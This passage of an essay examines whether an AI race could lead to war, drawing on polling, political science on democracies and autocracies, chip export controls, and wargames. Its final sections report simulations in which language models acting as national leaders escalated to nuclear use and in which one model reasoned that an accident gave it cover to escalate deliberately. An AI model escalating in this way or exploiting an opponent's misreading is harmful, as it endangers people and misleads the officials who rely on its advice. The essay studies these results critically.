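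The administration did little to prepare the public. Georgetown University's *Does U.S. Public Opinion Support President Trump on the War in Iran* contrasts this with 1991, when Bush spent months building a coalition and making his case. In a Quinnipiac poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), 55 percent did not think Iran had posed an imminent threat, and 62 percent said the administration had not clearly explained its reasons. Partisanship also mattered. In mid-April, 89 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of independents opposed the war, compared with 20 percent of Republicans. On Baum's account, Democrats and independents were the groups that could have produced a rally.

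Voters also cared a lot about how long the war would last. RealClearPolling's *U.S. Public Opinion and the Widening Mideast War* reports a CBS News/YouGov poll in which 76 percent supported the war if it lasted only days or weeks. But by 9 March, 71 percent told Quinnipiac that it would take months or longer. A president who thinks AI can deliver a quick victory might take the CBS result as permission to attack, but voters may not believe the war will be short.

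Public opinion didn't prevent the war, and the war seems to have done Trump only modest political damage. His approval was about five points lower in mid-August than before the war. Sanders and Thomson-Deveaux (2026), reporting on a June poll, found that most Americans disapproved of how he was handling Iran, but his overall approval held steady. He also can't run for president again, so voters can punish only his party. Ramsay and Gallagher thought in August that the war was adding to Democratic support in the congressional elections, but couldn't yet say by how much.

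### Whom voters would strike

Experiments can show which kinds of attack voters would support before any attack happens. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) told people in the United States and Britain about a country developing nuclear weapons and asked whether they would support a strike on it. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. Support was substantially lower for striking a democracy than for striking an otherwise identical non-democracy. Respondents found the democracy less threatening and an attack on it less moral. They did not think attacking it would be much more costly or more likely to fail.

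Bassan-Nygate and colleagues included this experiment in their seven-country study, so the pattern isn't limited to Americans and Britons. However, Brian Rathbun, Christopher Parker and Caleb Pomeroy argued in 2025 that the apparent preference for sparing democracies is an artefact of experiments that fail to account for racism. Mark Bell and Kai Quek also reported in 2018 that people in China were just as reluctant to use force against democracies. If citizens of an autocracy share the preference, public opinion alone can't explain why democracies in particular keep the peace with each other.

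No published survey seems to have asked voters whether they would support an attack on a rival's AI facilities. The nuclear experiments are an imperfect substitute because people already know what a nuclear bomb does, but a government would have to persuade many of them that a data centre was a threat and not an ordinary business. Support would probably depend on whether the attack used missiles or malware, and on whether the target could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A survey could vary these details along with the type of government, and tell some respondents that experts disagreed about the danger.

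### Democracies and preventive war

Randall Schweller argued in 1992 that democratic great powers do not fight preventive wars. He thought a declining democracy seeks an accommodation with a rising democracy but builds a defensive alliance against a rising autocracy. American alliances in the Pacific fit this prediction quite well. If he is right, the United States is unlikely to start a preventive war against China.

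Jack Levy disagrees that democracies avoid preventive war. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 both had preventive motives. So did the bombing of Osirak and the later attacks on Iran. None of the targets was a great power, so these cases don't refute Schweller's narrower claim, but they show that elections and public debate don't always stop a democracy from striking first when the target looks weak.

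The evidence for the narrower claim is also thin, because few democratic great powers have faced a rising great power. The United States did not attack the Soviet or Chinese nuclear programmes, which fits the claim, but an autocracy with the same doubts about whether an attack would work might have held back too.

The democratic peace is a finding about pairs of democracies, so it has almost no bearing on a race between the United States and China. Democracies have often fought autocracies, and the survey experiments suggest that American voters would be more willing to support a strike on China than on an equally powerful democracy. Describing the race as a contest between democracies and autocracies, as Dario Amodei does, could therefore make an attack easier to justify to voters.

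### How AI changes these incentives

Uncrewed weapons could weaken one of the main reasons voters oppose wars. *Losing on the Home Front*, a paper on battlefield casualties and the media, used surveys in nine countries that had troops in Afghanistan.

Deaths of a country's soldiers led to more news coverage of the war and more demand for withdrawal. The effect was much weaker when a major sporting match pushed the deaths out of the news. Losing a drone would presumably attract even less attention.

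American polls on Iran also suggest that voters are averse to US casualties. In March 2026, 33 percent favoured air strikes on military targets in Iran, while only 12 percent favoured sending ground troops. But this aversion doesn't make voters peaceful. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which an invasion might kill 20,000 US troops and a nuclear strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. War on the Rocks reports that 40.3 percent preferred the nuclear strike even when the choices included a diplomatic deal.

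If AI made war less destructive, even slightly biased leaders could cause one. In the example from Jackson and Morelli, suppose AI cut the wealth that war destroys in each country from 10 to 2. A leader with a bias above 1.1, rather than 1.5, would then want war. An unbiased rival would pay no more than 2 for peace, so war would become unavoidable at a bias of about 1.2 instead of 3.

A war between the United States and China would be expensive, however many drones they used. The Iran war was unpopular from the start for reasons that had little to do with American deaths, and in late March two-thirds of Americans expected it to raise petrol prices. A war over Taiwan would probably do far more economic damage. Uncrewed weapons seem more likely to tempt leaders into a first limited step, such as a drone strike or a blockade, than to make voters accept a major war.

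AI could also leave voters and legislators less time to object. *Computer says, “war”?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways existing AI could influence a decision to go to war. An automated defence might respond to a cyberattack or a hostile drone before anyone had chosen to fight, or leaders might rely on a system that predicts threats and recommends a response. Erskine and Miller worry that people defer too readily to such systems, and that leaders could use them to avoid moral responsibility. If voters accepted a leader's excuse that the machine had been wrong, they would punish the leader less for a failed war, which would also increase political bias.

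In a CNN poll at the start of the Iran war, 62 percent of Americans said Trump should need congressional approval for further military action. But sabotage of a rival's AI would probably begin in secret, and Congress can't debate an attack it doesn't know about. Secrecy also lets a leader back down without facing audience costs, because the public never saw the threat. It could therefore make the first attack more likely but a public spiral of retaliation less likely. The lower risk of a spiral disappears if the attack leaks or causes a blackout that the public notices.

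Campaign promises, however, can make it harder for leaders to compromise, because voters may punish them for backing down. Mike Johnson told Americans that losing the AI race to China would be "a threat to every single American", according to CBS News. A president who had said the same might lose voters' support by accepting a compromise.

Suppose again that A can expect 0.5 of a disputed stake from fighting and that B will concede up to 0.7 to avoid a war. A's leader publicly promises to get at least 0.65 and would suffer a political loss worth 0.15 for accepting less, so the leader would now rather fight than break the promise. If B's leader has promised to give up no more than 0.6 and would suffer the same loss for conceding more, no settlement is acceptable to both. Neither country's military strength has changed, and without the promises they could have divided the stake peacefully.

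American voters might also rally more strongly against China than they did against Iran. Leading Democrats and Republicans have both warned about falling behind China in AI, and Lian and Oneal found larger rallies when both parties backed the president. Agreement between the parties could fade once a war caused hardship, but by then the United States would already have decided to fight.

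## Evidence on autocracies and leaders who depend on growth

Xi Jinping does not have to win contested elections, but like any autocrat, he could still lose power. Most autocrats who fall are brought down by insiders. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds fell to coups and about a tenth to popular uprisings. Protests still matter, because they give rivals a chance to oust the ruler and because soldiers may refuse to shoot protesters.

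Economic growth pays for the jobs, contracts and favours that keep an autocrat's officials and generals loyal, and it gives ordinary people a reason to put up with a government they did not choose. A leader is growth-dependent if their hold on power rests largely on delivering growth. The usual example is China, where officially reported growth fell from more than 10 percent in 2010 to about 5 percent in 2025. But the Communist Party also relies on nationalism, censorship and the police, and outsiders can't tell how much of its support comes from growth.

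### Why a ruler without growth might fight

Suppose, for illustration, that a ruler has a 90 percent chance of staying in power if the country is at peace and growing, but only 60 percent if it is at peace without growth. Winning a war would raise the chance to 95 percent, and losing would cut it to 30 percent. If the country has a 60 percent chance of winning, going to war gives the ruler a 69 percent chance of staying in power (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3). That is better than 60 percent but much worse than 90, so only the ruler without growth gains by fighting.

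The ruler with growth would need a 92 percent chance of victory before war became attractive, while the ruler without growth would need only 46 percent. A slump could therefore lead a ruler to start a war that the country would probably lose.

This is the logic of diversionary war, a conflict that a leader starts or escalates to strengthen their position at home. The standard example is Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands, a British territory. Argentina's military government faced inflation of more than 100 percent and a large union protest on 30 March. It invaded three days later, and crowds cheered it for a while. Britain retook the islands in June, and the junta's leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, lost power within days. However, the junta had begun planning the invasion months earlier, and its officers had long wanted the islands for their own sake, so trouble at home probably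 explains the timing of the invasion better than its aim.

A ruler's fate after losing office also affects the decision to fight. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), argue that leaders make concessions more readily if a bad outcome is unlikely to remove them from office and if losing office is not too painful. Unlike a defeated president, who can retire, a defeated dictator may face exile, prison or death. In the example, war raises the second ruler's chance of staying in power by 9 percentage points. If staying in office is worth 1 more to this ruler than a comfortable retirement, that increase is worth 0.09. If the alternative is prison and staying in office is worth 10 more, the increase is worth 0.9. A ruler who put the war's harm to the country at 0.5 would fight only if the alternative were prison.

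Debs and Goemans found that their theory correctly predicted which kinds of non-democratic regime were more often involved in war. Chinese leaders have fared very differently after leaving office. Zhao Ziyang, whom the party removed in 1989 after he sympathised with the Tiananmen protesters, spent the rest of his life under house arrest, while Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, retired on schedule.

### Types of autocracy

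Jessica Weeks's *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) sorts autocracies by whether insiders can remove the leader and whether those insiders are civilians or soldiers.

| Type | Can insiders remove the leader? | Main insiders | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Yes | Civilians | Soviet Union after Stalin |
| Junta | Yes | Officers | Argentina in 1982 |
| Boss | No | Civilians | Soviet Union under Stalin |
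| Strongman | No | Officers | Uganda under Idi Amin |

Weeks expected machines, the civilian regimes with powerful insiders, to be the most cautious, because civilian officials can punish a leader for a reckless war and are more sceptical of force than officers are. Soviet leaders, for example, removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 partly for his handling of the Cuban missile crisis. Nobody can easily restrain a boss or a strongman, and people who reach that position also tend to be readier to use force. Weeks found that machines started military conflicts no more often overall than democracies did. *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* (Butler 2004) summarises earlier work that pointed the same way, with single-party regimes somewhat more peaceful than other autocracies and personalist ones more prone to conflict.

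China after Mao, with its term limits and collective leadership, resembled what Weeks calls a machine. Xi has since ended the presidential term limit and taken a third term as party leader. In October 2025 the party expelled one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces. If China has moved towards one-man rule, Weeks's reassuring result about machines applies to it less. Such purges may have made the army less ready to fight for now, but they have probably also made its commanders less willing to tell Xi that an invasion of Taiwan would fail.

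Partial democracy may be more dangerous than dictatorship. Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström (2011), in *Domestic Political Survival and International Conflict*, explain why with a model in which citizens differ in how much they dislike aggression. Suppose attacking a peaceful rival brings a gain of 1, staying peaceful when the rival attacks brings a loss of 3, and the other outcomes bring 0. A citizen whose dislike of aggression subtracts 2 from the result of attacking prefers peace with a peaceful rival, because attacking would bring 1 − 2 = −1 instead of 0. The same citizen wants to fight an aggressive rival, because −2 is better than −3. The model assumes that the typical citizen has these preferences, but that some hawks always want to attack and some doves never do.

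- In a full democracy, the leader has to satisfy the typical citizen, who punishes needless aggression but also punishes weakness against a threat.
- In a limited democracy, hawks can bring the leader down for looking weak, but the more peaceful majority can't remove an aggressive leader.
- A dictator does not have to satisfy either group.

Baliga and colleagues tested the model on militarized disputes from 1816 to 2000 by comparing each pair of countries before and after their governments changed. Two limited democracies were more likely to have a dispute than any other pairing. If both became dictatorships, the likelihood fell by roughly 35 percent. The pattern is strongest before the Second World War, when Britain, France and Germany were all limited democracies at some point. Few countries have been since. Maxmen's *Is Democracy Good for Peace?* quotes a description of Iran as a weak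 dictatorship of this conflict-prone kind.

Neither the United States nor China is a limited democracy by these measures, so another result from the same study applies to them more directly. Full democracies became aggressive faster than any other type of regime as the countries around them became more hostile. An AI race that convinces both countries that the other is a threat might therefore change American behaviour more than Chinese. A weakening of Xi's government could also matter, because a successor who needed nationalist support but could ignore everyone else would be in much the same position as the leader of a limited democracy.

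### Slowing powers and China's record

Michael Beckley thinks the danger comes from rising powers whose growth slows. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), he looked at great powers over the past 150 years whose economies grew unusually fast and then slowed sharply for years. They usually cracked down on dissent at home and expanded abroad in search of markets and raw materials. The United States did so in the 1890s, when it annexed Hawaii and took the Philippines from Spain. Beckley sees China as the latest case, with its ageing population, heavy debts and increasingly hostile trading partners.

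There are few such cases, and expansion is not the same as war with another great power. Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent's *Graceful Decline?* (2011) is more hopeful. It studied 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the international rankings, and found that the declining power cut back its foreign commitments in between 11 and 15 of them. Both findings can be true, because a country whose growth has slowed may still be catching up with its rivals. China could fit either pattern, depending on whether AI restores its growth or leaves it further behind.

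China's history fits poorly with the theory of diversionary war. In *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation*, Fravel (2005) found that China had settled 17 of its 23 territorial disputes, often with substantial compromises, and that its leaders were more likely to compromise when they faced threats at home. Fravel's examples of such threats are the revolt in Tibet, the instability after the Great Leap Forward, the crisis of legitimacy after Tiananmen and separatist violence in Xinjiang. A government fighting rebels near a border needs the neighbouring state to close the border and deny the rebels shelter, and it can offer territory in return.

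China's territorial compromises are strong evidence against assuming that an insecure Chinese leader will look for a foreign enemy, but much weaker evidence about Taiwan. Most of them were over remote land borders. China has never offered a compromise over Taiwan, whose government could do little to help Beijing control unrest on the mainland. *Things Fall Apart* (Fravel, 2015) also describes China asserting its maritime claims more firmly, which was damaging the good relations it had built with its neighbours.

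*Power Shifts and Escalation* (Fravel 2007) attributes most of China's uses of force in territorial disputes to a decline in its position, measured by how much of the disputed land it holds and how much military power it can bring to bear there. A state whose position is getting worse has a reason to seize land or show resolve before it gets worse still. On this evidence, Chinese leaders would be more likely to attack Taiwan because American and Taiwanese drones were making the island harder to take than because unemployment was rising at home. Arming Taiwan with AI-enabled weapons could make an invasion more tempting until the weapons are in place, and deter one after that.

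### How AI could change a ruler's calculation

An AI boom would give rulers more to lose from war. For example, if war ended the boom and left even a victorious ruler with only an 85 percent chance of staying in power, a ruler with a 90 percent chance in peacetime could not improve those odds by fighting, even if victory were certain. Rendall and colleagues add that growth from AI might ease international tensions, encourage liberalization and largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict.

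Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cut China's output by almost 17 percent in the first year and America's by almost 7 percent. Richer economies that relied even more on chips and electricity could lose more. But an economic boom would also pay for a stronger army, and a ruler who expected a quick victory might expect little economic damage.

A bust would have the opposite effect, leaving the ruler less secure at home and with less growth to lose by going to war. A government that had borrowed heavily to build data centres nobody needed would have to explain the waste to a public that was already poorer. Losing the race to a rival could be worse, especially for a ruler who had promised technological greatness. That ruler would have a domestic motive for war as well as the preventive one, although Fravel's findings suggest that the same weakness might lead to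 compromise.

Mass job loss could make people less willing to accept a government's rule even if the economy is growing. In June 2023 China's official unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 reached 21.3 percent, and the government then stopped publishing the figure for several months. If AI took over much of the office work that graduates hope to do, the economy could grow quickly while many families became worse off. A government could tax the companies that gained and share out the money. If it did not, the ruler could be in the same position as one whose economy was not growing.

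AI gives rulers other ways to stay in power. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues matched records of protests in China with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition technology. Unrest led local governments to buy more of it, and these purchases reduced later unrest. A ruler who can prevent protests this way has less need to distract the public with a conflict abroad.

If better surveillance raises the second ruler's chance of surviving peace without growth from 60 to 80 percent, peace becomes safer for the ruler than war, which offers a 69 percent chance of staying in power. But surveillance may also protect a ruler who has lost a war. If it also raises the chance of surviving a defeat from 30 to 70 percent, war offers an 85 percent chance of staying in power (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.7) and is again the safer choice. Whether surveillance makes war less likely therefore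 depends on whether it works better against ordinary discontent or against the anger that follows a defeat.

The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that dictators might come to hope for absolute power without needing other people's support. Because a nuclear war would be very unpopular, this would weaken one of the checks on them. Even elected leaders might come to believe that elections would no longer decide their future. The essay offers no data on this, but events in Russia show that an autocrat can still need public cooperation to fight. When Vladimir Putin called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, protests broke out and hundreds of thousands of people left the country. His government later offered high pay to attract volunteers. A leader with an army of drones and a police force of machines would not need volunteers to fight or officers willing to shoot protesters. Insiders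 could still mount a coup, particularly those who controlled the machines.

### Trade expectations and Japan in 1941

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that dependence on trade can encourage either peace or war, depending on whether a state expects the trade to continue. A dependent state that expects it to continue has good reason to stay at peace, because war would interrupt it, but a state that expects to be cut off may fight to secure its imports.

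Suppose a state values trade at 3, the loss of trade at −4 because its factories rely on it, and war at −2. If it sees an 80 percent chance that trade will continue, the expected value of peace is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. At a 20 percent chance, the expected value is −2.6, which is worse than war. The state fights if it puts the chance below about 29 percent. A less dependent state, which values trade at 1 and its loss at −1, never fights for this reason, because even a complete cut-off is better than war. Dependence therefore raises the value of peace while relations are good, but it also makes war more likely if they turn bad.

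Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor is the best-known case. The United States supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and his officials turned the freeze into an oil embargo. Britain and the Dutch government in exile imposed similar restrictions. Japan had enough oil for perhaps two years. At the end of July the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that he was not certain of victory, but that if war was coming, it was better to fight before the oil ran down. In December Japan set out to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies and attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to stop it from interfering.

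This fits Copeland's theory closely, including the willingness to fight at poor odds. But the embargo was a response to Japanese expansion, and Japan had been at war in China since 1937. Japan could probably have regained its oil supply by withdrawing, but its leaders, many of them military officers, would not accept that. Copeland answers that Japan expanded partly because it feared losing access to markets and raw materials, a fear that the trade barriers of the 1930s had made worse. If he is right, the embargo only made an existing fear more acute, but if he is wrong, a more peaceful government might have faced the same embargo without going to war.

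### Chip controls and the risk of war over Taiwan

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them in October 2022, and tightened the rules over the next two years. In January 2026 the Commerce Department eased the rules for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. Instead of presuming it would refuse licences, it began deciding case by case, and it limited China's purchases to half the amount sold to American customers. It kept the stricter policy for more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line. Licensed H200 sales continue, so China is only partly cut off from advanced chips.

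Copeland's theory suggests two ways the controls could make war more likely. They could convince Chinese leaders that the United States will never let China catch up, which would make peace look less valuable. They also reduce what China would lose if a war wrecked Taiwan's chip factories, which some people call Taiwan's "silicon shield" because both great powers need them. If only American companies can buy the best chips that Taiwan makes, destroying the factories would hurt the American AI industry far more than China's. A Chinese government that feared an American superintelligence might then have a reason to attack Taiwan beyond the territorial dispute, because it could sabotage American AI without striking American soil.

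But the comparison with Japan has serious weaknesses. The oil embargo threatened to paralyse Japan's forces, because their ships and aircraft could not run without oil. A chip embargo would slow China's progress over years, but China could keep using the chips it already owns, its own companies make less advanced ones, and its army can fight with weapons that don't need a frontier model.

Conquest would also bring China much less than it brought Japan. Japan restored much of the captured oil production by 1943, although the Dutch had sabotaged the wells. Taiwan's chip factories depend on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, American software and thousands of engineers, and would probably stop soon after an invasion. China could deny the factories to the United States by attacking Taiwan, but it would have little hope of using them itself.

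Supporters also argue that the controls deter war directly, by slowing the Chinese army's use of AI and making an invasion less likely to succeed. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, because military systems can run on older chips and, as Scharre points out, adoption matters more than access to the most advanced technology. If the controls do give the United States and Taiwan a growing military advantage, they may also cause the kind of decline in bargaining position that Fravel links to China's past uses of force.

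China can retaliate without going to war, an option Japan lacked. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors, electronics and weapons. This leverage gives Washington a reason not to cut China off completely and Chinese leaders some hope of bargaining for better access. China's claim to Taiwan is also decades older than the AI race, and a declaration of independence by Taiwan would probably matter more to Beijing than any chip rule.

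The controls in place in late 2026 probably add little to China's motives for war, since China still has some access to chips and can expect its own chip industry to improve. The risk would grow if Chinese leaders feared domination by an American superintelligence and believed they could catch up only with chips they could not obtain.

Selling China more chips would not necessarily reduce the danger. In the trade example, the state that gained the most from trade was the one that might fight over losing it. If Chinese companies built their AI on American chips and Washington then stopped the sales during a crisis, the shock could be greater than if China had never had the chips. Chinese regulators seem to worry about this, and in 2025 they told leading technology companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips. By Copeland's logic, limited sales that both sides expect to last are safer than larger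 sales that the next president might cancel.

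## Wargames, simulations and forecasts

No two nuclear powers have yet faced a crisis over AGI, so there is no historical evidence of how their leaders would behave in one. Researchers have instead asked people or language models to play through invented crises, built mathematical models of the race, and asked experts to estimate the odds of war.

### RAND's games about AGI

In a wargame, players act as decision-makers in a scenario that unfolds over several turns. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the institute has run hundreds of simulations about advanced AI for policymakers, company leaders, academics and international partners. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario, Two Moonshots, in which the players advise the US president.

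The game begins with a report from American intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for direct support. The players have to decide whether to believe either claim. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and they also saw ways to give AI companies access to sensitive or classified data.

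The players' views of AGI largely determined how risky a response they would accept. Those who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

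In the theory of preventive attack, too, the risk of war depends a great deal on whether leaders expect a decisive advantage. The game also shows that people can read the same briefing and reach opposite conclusions about whether to expect one. The risk could therefore depend quite heavily on who happens to be advising the president.

However, China's decisions were scripted, so the game can't show whether the American response would have provoked a Chinese one. The recommendations to "counter China's AI progress" could also mean anything from export controls to sabotage.

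RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on Robot Insurgency covers another scenario, in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. The players most needed analysis of who or what was behind the attack, since this would shape how other countries responded. A government that wrongly blamed a rival state for such an attack might retaliate against that state.

An article in War on the Rocks argues that wargames are most useful for showing how and why players reach their decisions, particularly if researchers run a game only once or twice. They are much less useful for estimating how often something would happen. The article also argues that most wargames that claim to be analytic have too few controls and don't properly account for chance or bias. Six runs of Two Moonshots are enough to show which beliefs divide American advisers, but too few to estimate what share of real advisers hold each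 belief.

### Experts and language models in a Taiwan Strait crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger and better-controlled game with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. In the scenario, set in 2026, an American carrier strike group faces many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The president wants to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order.

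Each team first recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied what they told teams about the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. In the second move's scenario, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The teams then had to respond to a China that was trying either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

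China's behaviour affected what the experts chose, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. This suggests that people in a crisis may pay more attention to what the rival seems to want than to how reliable their own AI is. The evidence is fairly weak, because with about 24 teams on each side of the comparison, only a gap of at least around 40 percentage points in how often teams chose an action would be reliably detectable.

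Lamparth and colleagues gave the same scenario to three OpenAI models and had them simulate whole teams of experts. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5's teams showed no significant difference from the human teams on 16, GPT-4's on 10 and GPT-4o's on 9. The models may still have differed from the experts on those actions, because with 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, a test would miss a real gap of 20 percentage points about 40 percent of the time.

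The simulated teams also behaved in ways that real teams don't:

- Describing all the players as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their decisions.
- The players rarely disagreed, even when the instructions told them to discuss their way to an agreement.
- Adding the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often.

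The models' aggressiveness depended on how much discussion the researchers asked them to simulate. Lamparth and colleagues scored each team by subtracting the number of de-escalatory actions it chose from the number of aggressive ones. With longer discussions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became more aggressive and so more like the human teams, while GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the human teams. But longer discussions also led the models to choose more actions of all kinds, which can raise the score by itself. For example, if a team goes from two aggressive actions and one de-escalatory action to four and two, its score rises from 1 to 2 although the mix is the same.

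The study therefore shows that language models can be more aggressive than experts, but not that they always are. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) overstates the result by describing the models as significantly more aggressive.

### Language models as national leaders

Worries about machines in wargames long predate language models. When the US military first tried replacing human players with computer models, play became more "rational" but involved more use of nuclear weapons, according to a history of RAND's games in the 1950s that Lamparth and colleagues cite.

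In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models, including GPT-4, run invented countries. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and some developed arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. This is one of the few experiments in which an arms race arose from the players' own choices, but the models it used are now several generations old.

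Payne, of King's College London, used newer models in a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next action, announced what they intended to do and then chose what to actually do, without seeing the other's choice.

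The possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne numbered the steps to measure escalation, but showed the models only descriptions of them. The table shows how often each model reached each of four steps in its 14 appearances (a game against itself counts as two).

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or higher) | Tactical nuclear use (450 or higher) | Strategic nuclear threat (850 or higher) | All-out nuclear war (1000) |
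|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games. Nuclear threats seldom worked, as opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions. The ladder included eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them. The most accommodating action they did choose was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of all actions.

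### How the rules produced the 95 percent

The 95 percent figure attracted a lot of press coverage. AI Frontiers quotes a New York Post headline about "bloodthirsty" AI models. But the figure partly reflects how Payne counted.

The figure is a share of games, not of decisions. An average game had about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 decisions in total. Even if a model had only a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon at each decision, at least one side would use one in about 47 percent of games.

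The ladder also ranks a threat of strategic nuclear war (850) above the use of tactical nuclear weapons (450). A model that jumped straight to the threat would therefore seem to count as having passed the level for nuclear use without firing anything. In one game, Claude chose this threat and explained that it would keep the crisis below actual nuclear use.

Accidents also increased escalation in some games. Each time a model chose an action, there was a small probability that the game would replace it with a more escalatory one, and this happened at least once in 86 percent of games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars resulted from these accidents. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately.

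Finally, the prompts gave the models reasons to escalate. Some cast the model as the leader of a rising power and included the words "this opportunity may not come again". Payne found reasoning about closing windows of opportunity in every game with such a scenario and treated it as support for the theory that shifts in power lead to war. This is nearly circular, because the models were partly repeating their instructions.

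The prompts can't explain everything, however, because the results also depended heavily on which models played. In a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, even though one was slowly losing territory.

### Deadlines and misread accidents

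Payne's results on deadlines are probably the most relevant to an AI race. Twelve games had a stated deadline and nine did not. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every game it played against the other models and reached the level for tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its appearances. With one, it reached that level every time and won 75 percent of its games. Its median peak escalation level per game rose from 175 to 900.

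A government that expected its rival to reach superintelligence by a certain date would be in a similar position, because waiting would be no safer than losing now. GPT-5.2's behaviour fits the theory of preventive attack well. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as fear of a first strike or the collapse of the regime, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario. Language models were also trained on a large literature on Cold War strategy, so their behaviour may match the theory only because they have absorbed it.

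Attacks made under deadlines also surprised opponents. In two games, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would remain restrained, based on its record, just before GPT-5.2 launched its largest attack. A state that judged a rival only by its conduct in calmer times could make the same mistake.

Accidents worked much like private information, because only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Its opponent saw a deliberate escalation. Some models tried to exploit this confusion. Claude, for instance, reasoned that its rival might read an accident as part of a planned escalation, which would give it cover to escalate deliberately. A human leader might do the same, but one who badly wanted to avoid war could telephone the other side and explain.

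### Many single questions instead of a few long games

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank) and the company Scale AI wrote 151 nuclear scenarios and varied which country an AI model was advising. They put each version to eight models from American and Chinese developers five times, in English, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the model chose among not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

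In Jensen's study, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, far less often than headlines about Payne's games would suggest. They recommended nuclear threats more often, in between 8 and 22 percent of answers depending on the model. Both studies included GPT-5.2, so newer or safer models don't fully explain the contrast. The studies also differ in format, since a model answers only once in Jensen's study but must respond to an opponent over many turns in Payne's.

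The models' answers also varied when the same question was repeated, so an official who consulted a model once would get advice that depended partly on chance. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this for 42 percent of questions.

The models' recommendations varied widely with the country they were advising. On average, they recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use, and the models sometimes cited a country's actual policies. Sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible had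 a smaller effect, raising the rate by at most 8 percentage points.

One set of scenarios, about how strongly a state should intervene against another state's nuclear programme, comes fairly close to the case of a preventive attack on a rival's AI. Every prompt described a threat to the state's survival, but no model chose the strongest intervention in more than 9 percent of answers, and Claude almost never chose it. Most answers favoured an intermediate option. No one seems to have tested whether models would treat an AI programme the same way. If they did, they would mostly recommend pressure short of the most forceful option.

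The fixed options also affected the results. When the only choices were to cooperate with an arms control agreement or refuse, two of the models refused about 70 percent of the time. In a small follow-up, the researchers added "None of the above". The models picked it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Some of the refusals were apparently objections to unconditional promises, which most governments share, rather than to arms control itself.

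Jensen and colleagues also didn't ask human experts the same questions, so it's unclear whether an 8 or 22 percent rate of nuclear threats is high. Such rates can be unstable. One study they cite found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese instead of English.

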